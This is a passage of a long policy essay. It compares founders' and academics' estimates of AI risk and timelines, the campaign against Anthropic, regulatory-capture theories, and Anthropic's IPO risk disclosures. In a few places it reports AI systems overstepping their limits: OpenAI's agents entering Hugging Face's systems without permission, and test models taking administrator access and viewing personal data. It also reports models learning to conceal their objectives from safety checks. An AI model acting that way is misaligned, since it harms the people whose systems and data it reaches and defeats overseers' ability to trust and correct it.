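| Dario Amodei | October 2023 | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| Elon Musk | March 2024 | 10–20% | AI ending humanity |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction within 30 years |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things going very badly |
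| Yann LeCun | Cited in 2025 | Under 0.01% | Existential catastrophe |
| Metaculus users (mean) | March 2026 | 5%, of which about 3 points from AI | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause |

Amodei's and Musk's figures are two to five times the researchers' median, but the founders and researchers were mostly answering different questions, so the gap doesn't show how much more worried the founders are. A catastrophe for civilisation could include a permanent dictatorship or a terrible pandemic that people survive, so it is more likely than extinction alone. The researchers' question also had no deadline, while Hinton's 30 years would exclude a disaster in 2080. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists shifting definitions of "doom" among the reasons such estimates are hard to compare, along with different assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond.

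Three or four famous founders would not be a representative sample even if they had answered the same questions as the researchers. Interviewers ask Amodei and Musk to estimate the risk because both are known to worry about it. Nobody has surveyed the thousands of founders who build products on other companies' models, and their median estimate might be lower than the researchers'. A survey median also hides strong views, while interviews publicize them. Using the lowest share reported from the AI Impacts survey, about 500 of the 1,321 researchers gave an answer of 10 percent or more, so Amodei would not have been unusual among them.

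Picking famous academics would be just as misleading. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, according to Field, and LeCun puts it at practically zero. Their estimates are much further apart than those of the average founder and the average academic could be. This evidence suggests that the heads of frontier labs who talk about the risk give higher estimates than the typical AI researcher, though a large minority of researchers give similar ones.

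### How soon

The two groups probably differ more about timing. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* collected predictions that well-known people had made by 2025 about when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, Musk in 2029 and Hassabis between 2030 and 2035. Among the academics, Hinton's range was 2028 to 2030, earlier than Hassabis's, while LeCun thought it would take until the 2040s or later.

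The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a broader panel of academics, company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and members of the public. In spring 2026 the institute asked when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Those dates are about two decades later than the ones Amodei and Musk gave, though the milestone is also more demanding than most definitions of artificial general intelligence.

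The panel agreed much more closely about the near future. Panelists forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the same post on the Forecasting Research Institute's site. All of them answered before the acceleration that Amodei described in September, and some may now expect the later milestones sooner. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracked named forecasters and found that almost all who revised their dates in 2025 moved them later, while everyone who revised theirs between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

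*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares August survey answers from 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults, who were asked mostly the same questions. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91 percent of the staff and only 39 percent of the public expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

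The researchers then used each person's answers in an economic model. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the median American's beliefs implied US economic growth of 5.4 percent in 2030, while the median employee's implied 17.1 percent. Even the public's figure is well above the usual 2 or 3 percent a year.

Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. Sacher and colleagues concluded that the two groups reason about jobs in much the same way but have had different experience of AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of the staff and 26 percent of the public said it let them do some tasks in a quarter of the time or less.

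The study is useful but doesn't settle whether founders and academics differ, because it compared employees with the public. Anthropic also had an interest in the subject, and people who expect slow progress are less likely to apply for a job there. But if the same pattern holds for founders, they expect AI sooner partly because they see it doing work like their own every day, and writing code is among the things it does best.

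### Transformative AI and slow institutions

Some academics think the founders are asking the wrong question about timing. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is like electricity or the internet, which transformed the world but were nothing like a separate species. The essay was popular with people who found the talk of extinction exaggerated. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) developed the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November, while announcing a new research organisation, STABL.

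Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations change slowly, and that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on this than on its abilities. They sort views of AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take these bottlenecks seriously. They class many AI chief executives as "technological determinists", who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. To their surprise, they found that some of the industry's strongest critics also fit this category, because these critics focus on slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe. Amodei would fit both descriptions, since he has predicted that AI could compress a century of progress into a few years and he wants to slow AI down.

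Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Suppose it takes three years to find a promising drug and seven to test it on patients. If AI reduces the search to a week, the drug still takes about seven years to arrive, instead of ten. A better model will not shorten that much further, but faster and more efficient trials might. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform the institutions that cause this bottleneck rather than treat it as a reason to relax, and they disagree with people who would rather protect existing professions and rules from change.

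Bottlenecks like these hold back benefits more reliably than harms. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need a regulator's approval, and OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July without permission. Few outside institutions can slow down an AI company that is automating its own research. Kapoor and colleagues partly accept this, because they take the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to measure it. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents, the most neglected defence.

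They also dispute how close self-improvement is. Most tests of it use tasks with answers that a computer can check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between those and open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers from start to finish, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. The team intends to repeat the test with newer models. Outsiders can read the rejected papers, which is an advantage over Amodei's evidence, drawn from what he saw inside his own company. However, AI can speed up a lab without writing whole papers if it does the programming and runs the experiments, leaving human researchers to concentrate on choosing the questions.

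### Which harms matter most

Opinions about which harms matter most vary widely within both groups. In 2023, the critics at DAIR wanted attention on exploited workers and biased systems. Two MIT students spoke to signers of the pause letter, and most of the academics among them worried about misinformation, jobs and concentrated power. Amodei mainly fears AI that escapes control, people who use it for attacks, and governments that use it for repression. Bengio and Hinton share most of these fears, but Zuckerberg, a founder like Amodei, does not.

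Field's survey found two clusters of experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. This suggests a better dividing line than occupation, since founders and professors belong to both clusters. If AI is a tool, the danger comes from whoever uses it, and laws about hiring software, fraud or weapons make sense. If it is an agent, it may be dangerous even when everyone involved means well, so someone has to make sure it is safe before switching it on.

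The public's priorities differ from those of both founders and academics. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64 percent feared job losses from AI, the most common fear in every state. The next most common was dependence on AI for thinking, at 56 percent. Founders and professors who warn only about extinction are therefore not simply repeating the public's most common fears.

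### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which it had organised against the company. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control but still racing "to build it first". It also alleges that the company uses its safety image to attract investors and staff, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and lobbies for rules that serve itself. The signers concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

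The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Several founders also signed, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face; Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs River AI; George Hotz of the tiny corp; and Guillaume Verdon of the chip company Extropic. Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, started a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. He signed, as did Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who wants to prohibit superintelligence. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were not on the list on the day it appeared.

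*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 by 24 November. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the signers "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company convinced that its own dominance serves the greater good (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). People can sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks extinction is likely can object that Anthropic is reckless, and someone who thinks it is a fantasy can object that the company is using fear to gain power.

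The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the gap between the company's image and its conduct a "disconnect". Its charges include that Anthropic described self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, and that in February the company dropped its promises to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous.

The evidence on the lobbying charge is more mixed. Anthropic supported SB 53 and asked for a power to block dangerous models, which would restrict its own business. But a federal bill it had drafted leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill would override so much state law that it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing". A month later Amodei called for federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, which is a marked change if he meant it to replace the draft.

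Anthropic had already denied in February that the rules it supported were self-serving. In an essay on 30 November, twelve days after the statement, Amodei argued that only a law could make every lab comply. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic weakening its pledges by dropping a promise to pause unilaterally, since a cautious lab that stops may just be overtaken. But it doesn't explain why the company made the promise, or why anyone should rely on its next one.

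Some people who follow Anthropic closely gave it a mixed verdict. Mowshowitz credited it with a "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture". In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous writer CA23 suggested that Anthropic planned to race ahead to the most capable AI it could control, then use its lead to pause for safety research. CA23 thought the company's success had given it influence over policy and had probably improved its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 expected Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, which would leave almost no time for the research that was supposed to justify the race.

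*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. The list of signers fits that description. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Connor Leahy, a founder of Conjecture, both agree with Amodei that advanced AI could end in disaster, but they distrust him more than many people who think the risk is small do. A person's estimate of the danger therefore does not reliably predict how much they trust the companies.

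### People who are both academics and founders

Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, led AI research at Meta for years and started his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, after leaving at the end of 2025. He thinks that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that future systems will be controllable if people design them well. His new company works on a different kind of AI, which learns how the physical world behaves, so it benefits if investors believe him about language models. But he held the same views at Meta, even though the company was spending billions on language models.

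Fei-Fei Li is a Stanford professor and a co-founder of World Labs, which makes AI that generates 3D environments. She opposed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because she thought it would harm academic researchers and open models, and she has urged governments to base AI policy on "science, not science fiction". She then helped lead the expert group whose advice shaped SB 53. A reporter could accurately present her as an academic critic of SB 1047, a founder protecting her industry, or an adviser who helped California regulate AI.

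Many of the academics who warn about AI have also been founders. Hinton sold a small company to Google in 2013, Bengio helped start Element AI, and Russell signed the 2017 letter on autonomous weapons as a founder. The academics who signed the 2025 statement and the founders who run frontier labs often come from the same research groups and have read the same papers. Their beliefs about the technology are therefore unlikely to be completely different, and their current jobs differ much more.

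### Selection, access and funding

People who think AI will never amount to much are unlikely to start a frontier lab, as are people who think it is certain to kill everyone, unless they believe they can prevent it. Those who do start one tend to think that AI will be extremely powerful, that the danger is real and that their own company can reduce it. Risk estimates of 10 to 25 percent fit this group because they are high enough to justify a company devoted to safety and low enough to justify building the product. Founders may hold these beliefs sincerely and still be unrepresentative of people who have thought about the question.

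Academics are also a selected group. Universities reward specialisation, so a researcher who has spent ten years on medical imaging may have no particular knowledge of what happens when AI agents run a lab's experiments. When journalists call academics about human extinction, they usually choose ones who have already volunteered an opinion on it.

Founders have information that most academics lack. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used unpublished company data to argue that AI was already speeding up the development of AI. The company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Outsiders can't tell how much of that code was good, or how much faster the company's models improved as a result. Founders also see models months before their release, and one of the systems that broke into Hugging Face had not yet been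 released.

If the founders' warnings rest on private evidence, outsiders who see it should become more worried, and if they don't, that would count against the founders. Evaluators embedded in the labs could provide this test if the labs let them publish their conclusions. For now, an academic who discounts a founder's warning may be missing important evidence, but the founder, who owns shares in the company, is asking people to accept evidence they can't see.

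Academics have financial ties too, though usually much smaller ones. Some universities depend on technology companies for research grants, computing power or access to models, and a professor may hope for a job at a lab. Other academics depend on donors who worry about extinction. Musk's early gift to the Future of Life Institute paid for university research on AI safety. Jaan Tallinn was among the donors to LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio, a leading academic critic of the labs, founded in 2025. Tallinn has also funded one of the labs, and some of his money comes from investments in AI companies.

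## What founders gain and lose by warning of AI risk

Outsiders can't check much of what founders know about AI, so they often judge a founder's warning by what the founder stands to gain from it. Long before the AI industry existed, economists studied why companies ask governments to regulate them. Their theories differ in the behaviour they predict, so each can be compared with what founders have done.

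### Why a company might ask for rules

George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give a company money, keep out new competitors, restrict substitutes for its product or fix prices. Stigler tested this idea on the truck weight limits American states set in the 1930s. States tended to set lower limits where trucks competed most directly with railways and higher limits where farms had many trucks. An AI lab that wanted similar favours might ask for a licensing requirement that newcomers would struggle to meet, or for limits on free open-weight models.

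Regulators can serve an industry by being too strict or too lax. The commentator Erick Erickson, in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which protected established airlines from competition by approving no new major airline in 40 years. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes the Minerals Management Service, which benefited oil companies by enforcing its safety rules weakly. Its staff accepted gifts from the companies and rubber-stamped inspection reports before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. People who accuse AI labs of seeking capture usually mean that the labs want rules that keep competitors out, but a captured AI regulator could just as easily fail to enforce safety rules.

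Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how rules that serve private interests can win public support. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morals. Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in a 2023 essay, casting people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and chief executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. A founder like Dario Amodei could both sincerely fear AI and profit from regulation. The theory doesn't imply that a law is bad, since a Sunday ban might reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers support it.

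Also in 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman worked out when a company profits from raising its rivals' costs. Roughly, a rule has to raise the market price by more than it raises the company's own average cost. Suppose a lab with $17 billion in quarterly sales pays $10 million to comply with a law. If some competitors leave the market and the lab can charge 1 percent more without losing sales, it takes in an extra $170 million that quarter. If no competitors leave and prices stay the same, it loses $10 million. An annual audit doesn't make it more expensive to answer one more query, so it probably won't raise prices unless it drives competitors out or deters new ones.

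Under Michael Spence's theory of signalling, the best evidence of conviction is an action that would not be worthwhile for someone who was pretending. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief Dario Amodei promised substantial money to support a proposed law on testing frontier models and a plan to deal with job losses, partly "to signal our seriousness". But companies with purely commercial aims also spend heavily on laws they want, so the money alone doesn't show whether a founder is sincere.

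### The fixed-cost argument in numbers

David Sacks called Amodei's November 2026 proposals "regulatory capture". He argued that they would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, as VandeHei and Allen reported.

Suppose a federal law costs every AI developer $10 million a year, though the real cost would depend on the law. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, the law would cost Anthropic about 0.015 percent of its annual revenue. It would cost a startup earning $20 million a year half its revenue.

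Sacks is right about a law like that. But if the law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the main duties in California and New York do, the startup pays nothing:

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Cost without a threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $20 million | 50% of revenue | Nothing |
| Mid-sized lab | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
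| Anthropic at its third-quarter rate | $68 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

The mid-sized lab still pays a share of its revenue more than a hundred times as large as Anthropic's. That is unfair but probably won't put the lab out of business. The threshold could also discourage growth. A company earning $495 million that won a $10 million contract would cross the threshold and owe $10 million, canceling out the contract. It might turn down the work or sell itself to a larger company that already complies. Legislators could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

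The price of computing power keeps far more newcomers out than an audit would. Founders planning a new frontier lab and their investors would know that the lab will have to comply if it succeeds, but anyone able to spend billions of dollars on chips and training can afford $10 million for compliance.

Sacks's argument is more persuasive for open-weight developers, though their main problem is limits on releases rather than fixed costs. A rule against dangerous releases, like the one in SB 1047, could stop a large developer from publishing its model's weights. A startup exempt from the law might then have to buy from a frontier lab, and the lab would gain a customer even if it had no compliance costs.

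Revenue thresholds also leave a safety gap. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and customise, and that many developers of these models earn far less than $500 million. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a compute threshold instead. Models above it would need outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make the other risks worse. This threshold would cover a rich company with nothing to sell yet. It would also exempt most of the custom models that Sacks wants to protect, as long as the law did not treat each adaptation of a large model as a new model.

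The burden of a waiting period also varies between companies. If Anthropic has to wait 60 days before using its best new model in its own research, its loss depends on how much the model would have sped up that work. A lab far behind the frontier would lose much less. Amodei's proposed tests and embedded evaluators fit Sacks's description, but the wait would probably hurt the leading labs most.

### Would a captured industry ask to slow down?

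The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued that regulatory capture does not explain why AI companies would support a pause. When the Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out of the market, the established ones could keep selling tickets. A pause in frontier training would instead restrain the leading labs and let weaker ones catch up, so it would be odd for a market leader to want one.

However, the commercial explanation can be adapted to fit a pause. Labs have to keep training new models because customers leave for better ones. Suppose a lab sells $20 billion worth of access a year and spends $4 billion developing each new model. Before other costs, it keeps $12 billion if it needs two new models a year and $16 billion if it needs one. If all labs slowed down together, each could sell its existing models for longer. They might also face less pressure to cut prices. *Anthropic's growth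 slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026.

But this only works if customers have no better alternative. A slowdown limited to American labs would give Chinese and open-weight developers time to catch up, and the American labs would still have to pay for the computers they had already ordered. Founders motivated by profit would therefore have much more reason to support a slowdown that covers everyone than one that covers only American labs. Sincere concern about safety would lead them to the same preference, so it's hard to infer their motives from it.

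In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, the conservative columnist Timothy Carney (2026) agrees that "capture" is the wrong word but still faults the labs. He argues that big business doesn't need to capture these regulations because it created them, and he calls the result "regulatory robbery". A month later, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked, which supports his claim about who creates the rules. California's SB 1047 fits his claim less well, because nonprofit groups sponsored the bill and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

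Regulation could be good even if Carney is right that large labs would profit from it. Drug companies and patients both benefit when a government keeps competitors' untested drugs off the market. The accusation of self-interest is a reason to examine a bill's details closely, especially who chooses the inspectors and who is exempt. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, favoured regulating AI but warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the regulation. That seems the right response to Carney's complaint, though governments will still need people who understand frontier models to write good rules, and most of those people work at the labs.

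### Publicity, recruits, customers and lawsuits

Warnings bring founders attention, and David Sacks has suggested that some of it is staged. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. This is unlikely, because Coxon gave up shares by leaving early.

There is better evidence that a reputation for caution helps with recruitment. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic was also growing quickly, and its shares were rising in value, so safety can explain only part of this. But a few hundred exceptional researchers can decide which lab leads. Many of them worry about what they are building, which gives founders a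 reason to warn of the risks even if they don't share that worry.

These recruits also make the reputation harder to fake, because they see how a lab treats safety and can resign or complain in public if its founders were pretending. The technology newsletter Newcomer argued that Anthropic has a long record of sincerity and that its support for regulation has also been good business. If caution is profitable, though, we can't tell from the company's success why its founders are cautious.

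According to Rijo, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. Banks and hospitals may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution, but nobody outside the company knows how many chose Claude for that reason. That reputation may also have put off some customers. Anthropic's refusal to remove two limits on military use started a dispute with the Pentagon, and the company told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

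Founders who fear lawsuits have a reason to keep quiet about risk. If a lab's chief executive has predicted that AI agents will attack other companies, and the lab's own agents then do it, the lab would struggle to convince a court that the attack was unforeseeable. A law that set out what labs must do might help them defend themselves by showing that they complied. Amodei wanted companies that comply to remain liable for carelessness, so he was not asking for all the protection such a law could give. When a company sells shares, however, its lawyers usually want it to disclose more risks, because investors can sue if it leaves out important ones.

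### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its share-offering documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June, three months before Amodei called for slower progress. It published the documents on 26 October and amended them on 2 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of the company's IPO filing is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's. In that section, Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. One model found a password, made itself an administrator and viewed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no sign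 that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Anthropic also warned that its models were getting better at evading some safety methods, for example by concealing their objectives, and that this could make their alignment harder to measure. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

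A company can be punished for misleading investors, so these statements deserve more weight than a sentence in an open letter. But they also have a legal purpose, and lawyers are seldom criticised for listing too many risks, so what the company emphasises is more revealing than the length of the list. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

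If Anthropic's founders thought that talk of extinction attracted investors, we would expect more of it in the parts of the filing that promote the business. Mowshowitz's reading therefore counts against the idea that the warnings are mainly marketing. It is also some evidence that Anthropic was not fully candid, because Amodei gave the public a more alarming account in September than the company gave investors in October. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company wrote little about the risks to people other than investors, and wanted AI companies to publish a second prospectus about those.

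#### The political price

Anthropic told investors that influential political figures had criticized its views on AI safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It said the possible consequences included investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. It still expects to continue its political advocacy.

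This risk had already happened, unlike many that companies list. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude in February, and in September he mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel". A founder who wanted only to please Washington would have chosen a less damaging position, at least while Trump was president. But Amodei may expect a friendlier administration later, in which case he is accepting some of the harm now in return for later benefits.

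#### The bill for computers

By early November, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Google's cloud business alone was due about $121.3 billion. Rijo describes the commitments as spread over the next two decades. Equal annual payments would be about $45 billion, two-thirds of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The real payments won't be equal, and Anthropic's revenue has been growing quickly.

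Mills reported that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Anthropic already had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power bought under expensive short-term contracts and $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. But it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it was in no danger of running out of money soon.

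These commitments make a long slowdown much more expensive for Anthropic. Its requests for binding limits are therefore more credible, because it would be asking the government to restrict its own business when it has enormous bills to pay. But it is also harder to believe that Anthropic would slow down for long without a law, since every month of lost growth would make those bills harder to pay.

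According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would admit embedded evaluators but that other measures to slow progress had to apply across the industry. It later made a small exception by delaying a training run for six weeks. It also told investors that recursive self-improvement was its core business plan and that it expected to lose to competitors if it failed to achieve it. When it amended these disclosures, it added that its models "may imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress.

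Amodei described self-improving AI to the public as a serious danger and to investors as something Anthropic cannot do without. Both can be true if every lab is in a race that no lab can quit on its own. In that case, a law would relieve some of the pressure on founders to race, as well as improve safety. But a founder who had stopped worrying about the danger would tell investors the same thing, and might still give the public the same warning.

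#### Who can make the founders change course

Amodei and Anthropic's other founders can't easily blame shareholders if the company becomes less careful. The founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects most of the board.

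This arrangement protects the founders from an investor who wants faster growth. It gives the public less protection from the founders because, as Mowshowitz noted, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. It also does not address competitors or the minimum payments for computers.

The share offering gives the founders mixed incentives. When they write about the dangers of AI, they also tell investors that their product is becoming extraordinarily powerful. But Amodei took some risk by publishing his first call for slower progress during the preparations, when he could have waited until the shares were sold. Two days later, Primack (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that the company was still likely to go public that year. The risk was apparently too small to worry the people arranging the sale.

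### Promises kept and dropped

Founders have also made promises about their own companies, and these promises are better evidence than their opinions. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined whether 16 companies had carried out the voluntary safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, scoring each company on a detailed list of publicly visible actions. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only slightly above half. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

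Those scores measure what companies disclosed, so a lab that protected its weights without saying how would score badly. Still, outsiders can judge only by what companies make public. The gap between OpenAI and the average suggests that the promises did not lead the companies to behave alike, although all of them could claim to have made those promises.

Other promises were easier to check because they had dates or amounts. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. In May 2024, after the leaders of the team doing that research had left, Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power. Elon Musk's xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework and published one in August. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both warned about extinction for years. Their companies' failures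 suggest that products take priority when safety work needs the same computers or staff time, though they don't prove the warnings insincere.

#### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, which said it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. The promise applied whether or not competitors stopped too, until Anthropic removed it in February 2026.

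Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if the most careful lab stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company also said that the science of testing was less clear-cut than it had hoped, because tests often could not show either that a model was safe or that it was dangerous. Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage governments to make similar rules, but most had not. It added that a company might not be able to achieve some of the old policy's strictest security measures without a government's help.

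Anthropic replaced the promise with regular risk reports, published safety goals and a commitment to match or exceed its competitors' efforts. It would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. OpenAI had made a comparable change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without similar safeguards.

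Anthropic's founders could have made the same argument about competitors in 2023, when they made the promise and attracted staff, customers and goodwill with it. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the company's valuation with the history of the promise. Anthropic was worth $4 billion when it had the binding commitment, $380 billion when it dropped the commitment and $965 billion by the time it prepared to sell shares. The writer does not claim that the higher valuation caused the change, but the figures illustrate the problem with a voluntary promise, which usually becomes more expensive to keep as the company succeeds.

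As far as outsiders know, Anthropic never had to pause under the old policy, so the company had sacrificed little for its promise before withdrawing it. In Spence's terms the promise was a weak signal, because a founder who didn't mean it could have made the same promise and dropped it at the same time. The episode is unflattering to Anthropic, but it also supports Amodei's claim that only a law can hold every lab to a slowdown, since his own company could not keep its promise.

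Anthropic had said it was asking for stricter laws because models had become so capable. Amodei added in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. By 2026 he wanted a regulator modelled on the one for aircraft. Anthropic asked for these tougher laws in the same year that it loosened its own policy, which is consistent with a founder who fears being the only careful one or one who wants everyone else to share the burden.

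### How AI companies influence policy

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024 about how the industry influences regulation. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems politicians discuss, came up in 15 of the interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. The experts mainly worried that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

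This differs from Sacks's account, in which frightened politicians pass strict laws that suit large labs. The interviews can't show which happens more often, because they record 17 people's concerns and don't measure influence. But a founder's open letter about extinction is clearly an attempt to set the agenda, whatever the founder's motive, and so is an investor's campaign to make politicians talk about competition with China instead.

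Federal lobbying records show how much companies spend but not what positions they take. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. By 2025 each was spending roughly $3 million a year, still far less than Meta, which spent about $24 million in 2024. Meta also lobbies on many other subjects, so the totals overstate how much more it spends on AI lobbying.

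Lobbying records list the bills and subjects that a company's lobbyists discussed, but companies don't have to disclose which side they took. A company could praise a bill in public and ask for exemptions in private, and the records wouldn't show it. The published letters on SB 1047 are more useful because they show what Anthropic and OpenAI asked for. The lobbying totals also leave out most political spending. Anthropic's two donations to Public First Action in 2026 came to more than ten times what it spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025.

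### What opponents of regulation stand to gain

Critics have examined the motives of founders who ask for regulation much more closely than those of its opponents. Yandle's theory applies to both groups. Some opponents sincerely believe that open models make the world safer or that governments will misuse power over AI, and they have allies who simply make more money without new rules.

Andreessen Horowitz presented itself as a defender of small companies, but it has also invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. Y Combinator usually receives about 7 percent of each startup it funds, so it gains if those startups avoid expenses. Jensen Huang, who opposed the call to slow down, sells more chips when labs train more models, and Sacks has a financial interest in AI companies. Financial interests don't show that any of these arguments are wrong, including Anthropic's warnings that AI is dangerous.

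Like Amodei's, their arguments can be tested by looking at what they do when their stated objection no longer applies. Andreessen Horowitz said SB 1047 would burden startups, but it also objected to SB 53, which exempts startups from its main requirements. The firm's concern about small companies may have been real, but it was not its only reason for opposing the bills.

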